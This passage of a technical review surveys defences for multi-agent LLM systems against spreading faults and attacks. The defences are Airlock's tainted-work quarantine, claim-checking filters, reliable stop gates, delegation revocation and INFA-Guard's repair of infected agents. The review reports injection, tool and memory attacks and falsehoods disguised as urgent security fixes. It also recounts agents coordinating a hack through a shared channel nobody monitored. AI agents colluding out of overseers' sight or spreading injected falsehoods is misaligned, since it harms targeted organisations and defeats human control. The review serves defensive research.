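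Agents keep working while Airlock calculates, and logs from different computers arrive at different times, so a cut that looks complete may miss a message if the log recording it hasn't reached the coordinator yet. Airlock handles this in three steps.

Airlock makes an initial cut, then labels all work that tainted data could still reach. Any new message or action from labelled work has to wait for Airlock's approval. If a deadline is very close, or if the initial cut can't block every path in time, Airlock also holds as many of the tainted work's outgoing links as it can.

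Next, the coordinator waits for each computer to confirm that the switches are in force and report how far its log had got at that moment. It reads each log up to the reported point, updates its record of what is tainted, and checks that no path to a protected action remains. Zhan and colleagues call the moment when all these checks succeed τ<sub>1</sub>.

Airlock waits until then to look for a less disruptive cut and release the holds it no longer needs. It applies any new switches before lifting old ones, and checks that each release leaves all the paths blocked. It does not restore withdrawn permissions.

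Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can go through after τ<sub>1</sub> if the alarm named the true source, every action passes through the supervising programs, and those programs work correctly. The labels are necessary, because tainted actions got through in 31 of 400 runs of a model of the protocol without full labelling. The proof doesn't cover the time between the alarm and τ<sub>1</sub>, which was 0.18 seconds in the median run and at most 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs.

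### Results from 54 faulted runs

The main comparison used seven workflows, each with seven agents spread over three sites. In one workflow, a wrong value passes from one team to another and reaches a device command. In another, an outdated setting stays in a long conversation after someone has corrected the source. In 12 of the 54 runs, tainted agents could also take unplanned actions and start new tasks.

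A run counted as clean if no tainted protected action went through after the alarm. Kept work was the share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone, weighted by the computation each task needed.

| Response | Clean runs out of 54 | Median kept work | Median control messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| G-Safeguard's rule | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% | 1 |
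| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% | 34 |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% | 7 |
| Hold only tainted outputs and actions | 54 | 94% | 7 |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% | 12 |
| Selective cut | 54 | 100% | 26.5 |

The responses that acted only on the source or its team usually failed because the bad data had already spread further. Stopping everything downstream was safe but wasteful because it also stopped later tasks that didn't use the bad data. Tracing made it possible to keep every run safe while preserving most of the healthy work.

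The comparison is weak evidence about G-Safeguard as Wang and colleagues designed it. Every response received one correct alarm naming the faulty source, so G-Safeguard's detector, which can flag further agents after every round, was not used. The test shows the weakness of cutting a single source's links late, and it ran on a platform built by some of Airlock's developers.

The selective cut's advantage over full quarantine is also less certain than their medians of 100% and 83% suggest. In the 48 pairs of runs where healthy work was at risk, the selective cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more of that work, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% interval −1.8 to +10.6 points, *p* = 0.185). In one combination of workflow and alarm time, the selective cut kept 51.5 points more than full quarantine, but in another it kept 30.9 points less.

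Simpler versions did about as well. Holding only tainted outputs and actions, without pausing any agent, kept a median of 94% and used about a quarter as many control messages as the selective cut. A quick method that picked switches one at a time, without looking for the best combination, kept 100%. The selective cut and the version that only held outputs and actions both contained the fault in all 12 runs with spreading faults. Zhan and colleagues report that this contradicted their prediction, made before the tests, that the selective cut would contain the fault in more of these runs.

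A larger gap appeared in ten runs of one workflow with the heaviest spread, where every tainted agent took unplanned actions and started new tasks. Both settings were clean in all ten runs, but full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the selective cut kept 100%. The two simpler versions weren't part of this test, so it is unclear whether finding the least disruptive cut saved the extra work. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the selective cut was clean 0.91 points more often than full quarantine but kept 0.76 points less work.

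Kept work also excludes the tainted tasks, which the team may need too. In the workflow with the heavy spread, the wrong value reaches the final report, which Airlock has to block because it is a protected output. A run can therefore score 100% on kept work and still end without the report the team was supposed to write.

### Controls in existing agent software

Developers already have some ways to stop agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol, lets agents built with different software exchange tasks. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, runs agents as steps in a graph and saves checkpoints as it goes. Zhan and colleagues ran the same workflows with both, though the LangGraph tests covered only three of the seven.

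| Control | Clean runs, ordinary fault | Clean runs, heaviest spread | Median kept work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all tasks | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the output and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | Not given |
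| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock: selective cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint, which LangGraph calls time travel, eventually finished a median of 100% of the healthy work. It kept only 16% without redoing it, because every step after the checkpoint runs again, including calls to outside services, according to LangChain's documentation page *use time travel*. In these tests, that meant re-running 111 tasks and repeating 25 outside actions. Some outside actions, such as sending a payment, would do harm if repeated.

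According to Airlock's abstract, it kept 68 to 96 percentage points more work than the existing controls. These figures come only from LangGraph. The 68-point gap is with blocking and resuming, which let tainted actions through in 12 of 18 ordinary-fault runs. The gaps with LangGraph's two clean controls were 82 and 96 points. Airlock's two settings again did not differ significantly; the selective cut kept an average of 2.9 points more work over 36 pairs (*p* = 0.46).

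Because of the extra logging, each hand-off between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 for A2A. But the total running time of a whole workflow stayed within 8.5% of A2A's in either direction. The delay would matter more for teams that exchange many very short messages.

### Meeting rooms run by 2026 models

The workers in the main comparisons were scripts that followed a fixed plan. This made the runs comparable, but a script always passes on bad data as the plan specifies, while a language model might ignore or correct it. Zhan and colleagues therefore also ran language-model agents on real lamps.

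A planner, two zone agents and three room agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, and a separate script controlled the lobby lamps without reading the calendar. In the runs with a fault, Zhan and colleagues corrupted one booking when either the planner or a single room agent read the calendar.

The 161 scored runs used six sets of models. Qwen 3.8 27B was used in 86 runs, and the others used Gemma 4 31B, GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4, Opus 5.5, or an Opus planner with Qwen agents under it. In every faulted run, including all 80 with Qwen, the model that read the corrupted booking accepted it, so newer models did not remove the problem.

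Without a defence, the Qwen teams carried out 60 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alarm, and the other teams carried out 75. With Airlock at either setting, the teams carried out none. Zhan and colleagues compared the logs with the lamps' recorded history and found that all 1,870 changes matched a command that Airlock had let through. None of the 704 lamp commands it held reached a lamp.

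When the fault was in the planner's reading, full quarantine left all six questions to the assistant unanswered. The selective cut let the assistant continue, and it answered five of the six correctly, missing only the one about the room with the wrong booking. When the fault was in one room agent's reading, the other two rooms still carried out all 20 of their lamp commands.

### Exposure is not the same as error

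An agent can receive bad data and still answer correctly, as the assistant did five times. Airlock marked the assistant as tainted because it had received the corrupted plan. The taint rule cannot separate answers that depended on the wrong booking from those that did not, so full quarantine discarded the five correct answers in order to stop one wrong answer.

The contract example has the same problem. By the end of round 1, agents 1 and 3 have read agent 2's false claim, and full quarantine would pause all three, including agent 1, the only one that had checked the claim against the contract. By the end of round 3, all five agents would be tainted, leaving no untainted work to keep. Tracing preserves the most work when a team has separate branches, such as lobby lamps that never depend on the calendar.

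*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar drawback in systems that label sensitive data. As labels spread to more tasks, the system blocks or quarantines more tool calls. Zhan and colleagues saw labels spread in a small trial with three commercial coding agents revising a document. Three pieces of text based on an outdated version were enough to mark 11 of 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. Reading a faulty text to fix it also counted as exposure, so the repair kept setting off new calculations. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person approve repaired work and clear its label.

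Even a correct trace does not remove bad data from an agent's memory. In the smart home with the late alarm, none of the responses produced a correct answer, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) addresses this with a separate method that traces a faulty memory to the actions it influenced and redoes the affected steps. That method also needs something else to find the faulty memory first.

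### When the alarm names the wrong place

Airlock's guarantee depends on an alarm that identifies the true source, and the main tests always supplied one. In practice, the first visible sign of a fault may be a wrong result several steps later. Airlock can then follow the provenance graph backwards and rank possible sources. In simulation, it ranked the true source first in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%.

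Zhan and colleagues also tried this in 36 real runs, starting from the top-ranked candidate. The ranking put the visible symptom first and the true source second in all 36 runs. Starting from the symptom was enough in 27 of them. The nine failures all came from a workflow in which a faulty plan fed several branches, so containing one branch left the others exposed. Starting from all the top candidates would catch more sources but also mark more healthy work as tainted.

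EdgeCitadel's own detectors flag agents that exceed their permissions or time limits. They caught 35 of 36 such faults, usually within 0.2 seconds. But they would miss the fault in the smart-home example, because a planner that writes a wrong time into a schedule doesn't exceed its permissions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, suggests that reliable fault detection is uncommon. Some part of the system detected the fault in about a third of the runs, but the response never removed the bad state. Most of the runs already contained evidence that could have been used to stop them. Airlock could help with the response, but only in runs where the fault is detected.

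The tests also leave out attackers who adapt. Zhan and colleagues assume that the supervising programs are trustworthy and that faulty agents don't try to get around them. An attacker who found a channel the programs don't record could pass on bad data without adding an arrow to the graph.

### Too many logs for one coordinator

Airlock failed when the team grew to 63 agents. Zhan and colleagues divided the agents among 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two computers and ran 22 tests. The coordinator couldn't read the logs fast enough. With 63 sites, it was typically 52 to 91 seconds behind, while harmful actions can follow within seconds of an alarm. It never reached τ<sub>1</sub>, and only one of the 22 runs was clean after the alarm.

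The coordinator did detect that its information was incomplete, and it neither declared a fault contained nor released any holds too early. That avoided false reassurance, but the tainted actions still went through. Zhan and colleagues say the current version is practical for up to roughly ten agents on three computers, and propose splitting the log reading among several coordinators. Their paper opens with a July 2026 incident involving nearly 20 times as many agents as the failed test, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and some 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

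The failure also weakens the evidence from simulation, which supplies 24,266 of the paper's recorded runs. In the simulator, all log entries are visible to the coordinator immediately. It predicted that all the runs with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten real runs were.

### Checking claims before anyone reads them

Tracing would matter less if bad claims never reached another agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, leave all agents and links in place and check each message before delivery. Their defence aims to lower the chance that one agent's error becomes the next agent's assumption. They describe the spread with this equation:

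*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) · *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) · [ 1 − Π<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − β · *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*)) ]

Here *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted a false claim by round *t*, and the product covers all agents that send to *i*. β is the chance that a sender that has adopted the claim passes it on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. In a fully connected team of five, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. An agent that reads the claim from two senders then has a 1 − 0.63² = 60% chance of adopting it in that round. If a filter lowered β to 0.05, the chance would fall to about 10%.

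From this equation, they derive a warning sign for when a small error will grow:

β · ρ(*A*) > δ

ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the communication graph, a number that reflects how strongly messages can circulate and reinforce one another. It is 4 for five fully connected agents and 2 for a five-agent star with two-way links. In a one-way chain it is 0, because no message ever comes back, so the rule predicts that errors will die out. Yet a test codeword reached 92% of agents in such a chain in the fitted model. The rule is about feedback, and it misses errors that simply travel from one end of a pipeline to the other.

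The filter splits each outgoing message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It labels a claim green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if it does neither. Green claims go through. If a claim is red, the filter returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. If the sender keeps repeating the claim, the filter eventually removes it and lets the rest of the message through. The fastest setting passes yellow claims on with a warning, the balanced setting checks those from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all.

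Xie and colleagues tested the filter on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with three kinds of injected falsehood: some stated plainly, some presented as company policy, and some presented as an urgent security fix. They counted an attack as successful if the final product contained the falsehood, which is a different measure from the share of agents giving wrong answers.

| Defence | Final product free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
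|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard on the order in which agents act | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept the falsehood out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of runs ended with a product that was both free of it and usable. Removing one claim from a message leaves the other agents the rest to work with. The strict filter's rate of usable results was five points higher than the fast one's, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

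Results varied by system. When falsehoods were disguised as security fixes, all three settings protected 76.7% of LangGraph runs and over 96% of AutoGen runs. Identifying bad claims without blocking them barely helped. When Xie and colleagues ran the strict filter this way, 3.1% of final products were free of the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, the stand-in for this filter is a response that blocks the faulty output, and it was clean in only three of 54 runs. This is not a fair test of the filter, because the stand-in acted only after an alarm, while Xie and colleagues' filter checks every message from the start. Airlock would still be useful alongside the filter, for false claims that get past it.

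The filter needs something reliable to compare claims with. In the contract example, if it had already confirmed the 30-day notice period, it would send back agent 2's claim of 90 days. Otherwise it would mark the claim yellow, and the fast setting would deliver it with a warning. The filter would treat an honest agent holding a signed amendment that nobody else had seen the same way, so that agent's evidence would get through only if the filter hadn't already confirmed 30 days. Every defended run contained an injected falsehood, so the tests don't show how often the filter rejects true claims in a team without an attacker.

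## Making a stop take effect in running software

Pruning and quarantine protect a team only if the stop takes effect when the defender orders it. Airlock could enforce its stops because its supervising programs controlled every outside action. Without such programs, deleting an agent's links in the communication graph may change only who reads its messages.

Suppose an online shop's refunds department has authorised a billing agent, and its deliveries department has authorised an order agent. At 10:00 a monitor flags the billing agent, and an operator deletes all its links and cancels it. Four things it left behind can still cause harm:

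| Left behind at 10:00 | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| A refund that the agent started at 9:59 | The money goes out at 10:01 |
| A payout helper, an agent that it started on another company's computers | The helper keeps making payments |
| An access token for the payment service, and a refund waiting in that service's queue | Another program uses the token, or the service pays the queued refund |
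| A note in a shared file exempting one customer from refund checks | The order agent reads the note and follows it |

### Actions already under way

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether stop commands prevent further outside actions in six agent frameworks, the software libraries that run agents and call their tools. The six were LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program recorded whether an action took effect during a pause for human approval or after a rejection, cancellation or timeout.

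| Failure | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|
| An action takes effect while a parallel branch waits for approval | All five frameworks that can ask for approval in advance |
| An action from before the pause runs again after approval | Both versions of LangGraph |
| A cancelled tool still takes effect | All six, for at least one kind of tool |
| A tool takes effect after the program reports a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

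CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

The billing agent's refund is an example of the third failure. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in its own thread kept running after the cancellation had reached the caller. Three of them stopped tools written as coroutines, which regularly hand control back to the framework, but the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not. An operator therefore can't predict what pressing "cancel" will do without knowing how each tool was written. According to Zhan and colleagues, the A2A protocol describes cancellation as an attempt whose "success is not guaranteed".

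Whether an approval step holds back an action depends on where the action sits in the workflow. Khan ran 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 actions scheduled to run at the same time as that step took effect during the pause, so even an immediate rejection would have come too late to stop them. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later took effect during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 that had to wait for the approval.

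Khan then had four language models choose the tool calls for three tasks likely to trigger the failure. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. It took effect every time a model requested it together with a harmless lookup, largely because the test workflow put the action alongside the approval step instead of after it.

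The failure may be rare in ordinary use. On customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Khan found 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, and none of them also included a lookup. But when GPT-4o was given tasks that required two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it issued both calls at once in all 500 runs.

### A gate outside the framework

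Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each outside action before a tool performs it. A request identifies the run, gives the action a key that stays the same if the framework repeats it, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse.
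3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule stops the billing agent's refund if it reaches SoundGate at 10:01, but SoundGate can't reverse a refund it released at 9:59.

In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked the failures found in each of the six frameworks, and in the 1,200 runs with live models, no action got through early. Lookups and other computing continue while an action waits. In 20 customer-service episodes, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes to customer records, adding about 1.1 milliseconds to each. Approval in that test was automatic and immediate, so the added time doesn't include how long a person would take to approve a change.

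Cancellation can disrupt more work by healthy agents, because it applies to a whole run. If the billing and order agents share a run, cancelling it also blocks the order agent's deliveries. To stop one agent alone, a developer would have to give each agent its own run.

SoundGate's guarantee covers only the tools connected to it, so a tool that a programmer forgot to connect can still act. Khan had the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, which makes a forgotten tool fail. Files and shared memory need further restrictions. A defender also has to trust the operating system, SoundGate itself and whoever approves the actions. Khan supplied formal proofs for a model of SoundGate's core rules, and the code matched that model in 12 million test operations. The proofs don't cover the rest of the program.

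### Agents that the cancelled agent started

A stop must also reach helper agents. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software that runs an agent, says a stop should end a chat's helpers, withdraw its open approval requests and prevent new tool calls. The guide marks all three as tested, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found the cause.

A simple way to stop a flagged agent's helpers is to cancel every agent below it. *xChk* (2026) describes an identity system that does this in production. When someone deletes a parent agent, the system revokes all its descendants and their API keys, the codes that let them use services. This works well if each agent has only one parent, but it can remove healthy agents that several others share.

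Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for shared agents. They draw a graph *G* in which an arrow means that one agent has delegated authority to another, starting from trusted sources called roots. When someone withdraws a delegation *e*, the rule is:

agents that lose authority = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a root can reach by following the arrows, and the backslash means "minus". An agent loses its authority only if every route to it used the withdrawn delegation.

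In the shop, suppose the billing and order agents have both delegated to a mail agent, which has delegated to a translator. Only the billing agent has delegated to the payout helper. The table compares VERA's rule with two simpler ones.

| Delegation withdrawn | VERA removes | Cancelling everything below removes | The same, within the shop's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds department to billing | Billing, payout helper | Billing, payout helper, mail, translator | Billing, mail, translator |
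| Billing to mail | Nobody | Mail, translator | Mail, translator |
| Billing to mail and order to mail, together | Mail, translator | Mail, translator | Mail, translator |

In the first row, a cancellation limited to the shop's systems removes two healthy agents and misses the payout helper on the other company's computers.

The last row shows why a system must process simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing either of the mail agent's delegations alone removes no agents, so a program that calculated the two results separately and combined them would leave the mail agent and translator active. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of roughly 40,000 random batches of withdrawals.

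Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on recorded LangGraph workflows. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, VERA always kept the agent, while cancelling everything below always removed it. The rule guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program applies the rule correctly. The researchers ran each workflow 20 times, so the 320 cases probably represent about 16 different situations. Shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, which is a better sign of the rule's practical value.

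VERA withdraws authority, but whoever runs the agent or service has to enforce the withdrawal. To do so, they must trust the signing keys of the companies involved and have complete records of which delegations each agent accepted. They must also receive notice of the withdrawal, which Liu and colleagues leave to other software to deliver. Until the notice arrives, the payout helper can continue to act.

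The rule also lets an agent keep its authority as long as it has one valid delegation, regardless of what it has read. If the billing agent misled the mail agent before 10:00, the mail agent keeps its authority through the order agent and can keep sending false messages. Tracing would mark the mail agent as exposed, while VERA would correctly report that it still has permission to act.

### Tokens and queued work

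Even after the payout helper loses its authority, the payment service may still have a refund in its queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why common signs of a successful stop are insufficient:

| What the operator sees | What may still be active |
|---|---|
| The service accepts the cancellation | The task itself, its helpers and messages already sent |
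| The agent's process ends | Remote tasks, tokens, timers and queued work |
| The service revokes the token | Other tokens derived from it, and work the service has already accepted |

The method ends all authority that depends on one root, here the refunds department's current authorisation. It first retires that authorisation in a central record, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then sets up a fence, a check at the point where an action becomes final, and refuses later actions that rely on the old authorisation.

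An action can still get through after the central record changes but before a service's fence is in place, and the service has to account for every such action. It also finds remaining tasks, tokens, timers and queued messages that depend on the old authorisation, then ends them or moves them to another valid authorisation. Two services can both have empty queues while a message is on its way between them, so a coordinator matches the messages sent between services with those received.

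To decide which shared work can continue, the method records every smallest set of roots that would be enough to authorise it. If *a* is the retired authorisation, the condition is:

work may continue if at least one sufficient set *S* does not contain *a*

The mail agent has two sufficient sets, {refunds} and {deliveries}, so it can continue under the deliveries department's authority. A large payment that needs both departments' approval has only one, {refunds, deliveries}, so it must stop. VERA's rule does not cover such joint approvals. The mail agent's current work must also switch explicitly to the deliveries authorisation, or it could keep using the one the operator has just retired.

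The final report has three possible results: the old authority can cause no further protected actions, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't reply, the evidence is insufficient, however long the operator waits. The report is more useful than a "cancelled" message, but operators may often get no definite answer if outside services don't support the method.

Zhu and Wang tested the logic without connecting to real services. In three runs that used only a cancellation or only the change to the central record, an already scheduled action still went through. Runs with fences blocked it, and it also stayed blocked in tests with a restart and an outdated process. All 17 test outcomes were as expected. These tests give little evidence about speed or how much healthy work would survive in a real team.

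The operator must have a complete list of the services involved and trust them to enforce their fences and report accurately. The method also does not undo past actions. If the payment service accepted the refund before its fence took effect, the shop would have to recover the money separately.

### Shared files and memory

The billing agent's note is still in the shared file. Yang and colleagues warn that stored information can restore an attacker's influence after the original exchange ends. When the order agent reads the note, it acts on it with its own valid authority, so neither VERA nor Zhu and Wang's method would stop it. SoundGate could hold the resulting refund for approval, but a person who sees the exemption in the file might approve it.

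To isolate the billing agent fully, the operator would also have to remove its access to the file and find out which agents have read the note. Like the smart-home assistant, the order agent would still have the note in its memory after someone deleted it from the file. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that undoing damage becomes much harder once agents share memory. Blocking all shared files would stop notes from spreading this way, but healthy agents would also lose documents they need.

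Agents can also find shared channels that nobody included in the communication graph. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate communicated through a shared resource, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second report, two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

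A graph of the permitted channels would have shown no links between these agents, so a pruning defence would have had nothing to cut. OpenAI says in its longer technical report that it plans to add monitoring and strengthen network and access controls across its research systems. The network and access controls can restrict a shared resource even if no one has recognised that agents can communicate through it.

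## Replacing or correcting agents instead of removing them

Even after an agent has been stopped throughout the system, its work still needs doing, and other agents that accepted its messages may keep repeating them. A defender can replace the stopped agent and correct any false information the others accepted from it.

Zhou and colleagues first tested how much the second problem matters. They planted attack agents in teams and compared a guard that dealt only with those agents with one that also dealt with infected agents. With the first guard, the ASR after three rounds was 11 points higher under memory attack and 30 points higher under tool attack, a gap that even perfect detection of attack agents would not have closed.

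### Judging an agent by its neighbours

INFA-Guard, the defence that Zhou and colleagues built on this result, extends G-Safeguard's graph neural network. It gives every agent two probabilities, one of being an attack agent and one of being infected. An agent that scores low on both is treated as healthy. Because infection changes an agent's replies, the network receives vectors for each agent's latest reply, the difference from its previous reply and the average of its replies so far. It also uses separate layers for early and late rounds.

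The neighbours provide further evidence, since an agent can catch a false claim only from an agent whose messages it reads. Training therefore adds a penalty for calling an agent infected when everyone around it looks healthy:

penalty for agent *i* = *P*<sub>inf</sub>(*i*) · (1 − highest *P*<sub>atk</sub> among its neighbours)² · (1 − highest *P*<sub>inf</sub> among its neighbours)²

Suppose an agent has an infection probability of 0.8. If its neighbours' highest probabilities are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.52. If one neighbour has an attack probability of 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

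INFA-Guard then adjusts the network's classifications with a set of rules. If an agent looks infected but has no flagged neighbour, INFA-Guard clears it if it is more than two steps from any known attacker and its infection probability has hardly risen. Otherwise, it flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour as the likely source. It does the same when a healthy-looking agent's infection probability rises sharply.

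These rules can also count honest persuasion against the persuading agent. If agent 2 in the contract example held a genuine amendment, agent 3 would be right to switch from 30 days to 90, but the switch could get agent 2 flagged. Zhou and colleagues' proof that every infected agent has a harmful neighbour assumes that agents never go from right to wrong by themselves. It also doesn't cover agents that were wrong from the start, which don't count as infected but can still mislead others.

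### A copy for the attacker and a rewrite for the infected

INFA-Guard replaces each attack agent with a copy of the healthy agent that has the lowest attack probability. The copy includes the language model, role, memory and tools, and the copied agent's latest reply replaces the attacker's. Infected agents stay, but GPT-4o rewrites their replies. Its instructions are to remove malicious or misleading content and to "Give the correct answer", taking the other agents' responses into account.

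In the contract example, a copy of another agent, such as agent 5, would replace agent 2 at the end of round 1, and GPT-4o would rewrite agent 3's reply. The chain would stay intact, and agent 4 would read "30 days" in round 2 if GPT-4o's rewrite was correct. GPT-4o would receive the question and the messages but might not have the contract itself, so it would have to choose between agent 1's reading and agent 3's claim about an amendment.

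### Results against pruning

The main tests used a random layout and the same kinds of attack as the tests of G-Safeguard. With GPT-4o-mini agents, the results after three rounds were:

| Test | ASR, no defence | ASR, G-Safeguard | ASR, INFA-Guard | Team score, G-Safeguard | Team score, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
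| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Memory attack | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

The two defences tied on arithmetic, where the attack was weakest. Most of the team scores are consistent with test sets of 60 questions, so the eight-point lead on CSQA amounts to five questions.

According to the abstract, INFA-Guard reduces the ASR by an average of 33%. That matches its average drop in percentage points compared with undefended teams, across these five tests and the same five with Qwen3-235B agents. G-Safeguard's average drop is 27 points, so repair adds about six points to what pruning achieves. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues' claim, INFA-Guard didn't have the lowest ASR in every test. Under tool attack with Qwen agents, its ASR was 3.7%, while AgentSafe, a defence that controls which agents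 may see which data, had 0.3%.

Under tool attack, INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard grew from 3 points after one round to 11 after three, which fits the idea that infected agents keep an attack going. Under memory attack, it already led by 11 points after the first round, and the lead then barely changed. Stopping later spread can't explain a lead that appears so early. More likely, GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, was supplying right answers.

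GPT-4o's help is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B is newer than GPT-4o and probably no worse at such questions, yet INFA-Guard still reduced the ASR of Qwen teams on CSQA to 13.4%, compared with 26.3% for G-Safeguard. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to run Huang and colleagues' inspector, which corrects the agents' messages, but the Qwen teams' ASR was still 76.3%. A comparison with GPT-4o answering the questions alone would have shown how much the team still contributed.

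Removing the repair step worsened INFA-Guard's results more than removing any other part. The attack success rate rose to 12.9% and the team score fell to 86.5%. This test removed replacement and rewriting together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

INFA-Guard's guard model used 7.2% as many input tokens as the agents and 9.3% as many output tokens. For the inspector, the figures were 227% and 75%. G-Safeguard needs no guard model. INFA-Guard would raise the bill by more than its token percentages, since its guard model, GPT-4o, costs far more per token than the agents' GPT-4o-mini.

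The detector also worked in larger teams without retraining. INFA-Guard reduced the ASR after three rounds from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. Zhou and colleagues report no runs without an attacker, so the harm from replacing or rewriting healthy agents by mistake is unknown.

### What a copied agent adds

Zhou and colleagues write that INFA-Guard preserves both the team's connections and the diversity of its responses. Copying keeps the connections but can reduce diversity.

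In the voting example, removing both attackers from a team of nine left seven honest agents and an 87.4% chance of a right answer. Suppose INFA-Guard instead fills both positions with copies of one honest agent, and the copies repeat that agent's answer. It then has three of the nine votes:

P(vote is right) = 0.7 × P(at least 2 of the other 6 are right) + 0.3 × P(at least 5 of the other 6 are right) ≈ 0.7 × 0.989 + 0.3 × 0.420 ≈ 0.818

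Copying gives 81.8%, much better than no guard (64.7%) but worse than removal. In a team without attackers, wrongly replacing two agents with copies lowers the chance from 90.1% to 81.8%, about three times the loss from wrongly removing them. If the copies made their own independent mistakes in later rounds, the chance would return to 90.1%. Since a copy starts with the same model, role and memory as the original, the true figure is probably between 81.8% and 90.1%.

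Copying works less well in teams whose agents have different roles. If the attacker is the only programmer and INFA-Guard replaces it with a copy of the tester, the team has two testers and no programmer. The copy also receives the tester's memory and tools instead of the documents and permissions the programmer's job needs.

INFA-Guard could also copy an attack agent into another position if that agent behaves well enough at first to get the lowest attack probability in the team.

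### Removal and guidance in the same test

*Who's the Mole?* (2025) introduced AgentXposed, a defence that questions agents and uses a personality model from psychology to look for hidden malicious intent. Its "kick" mode isolates a suspected agent, and its "guide" mode tries to persuade the agent to return to the task. Zhou and colleagues compared both modes with INFA-Guard. Both modes detect suspects the same way, so their scores allow a direct comparison of removal and correction. The table gives team scores for GPT-4o-mini agents after three rounds.

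| Test | No defence | Removal | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 41.7% | 51.7% | 46.7% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Tool attack | 33.3% | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| Memory attack | 63.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

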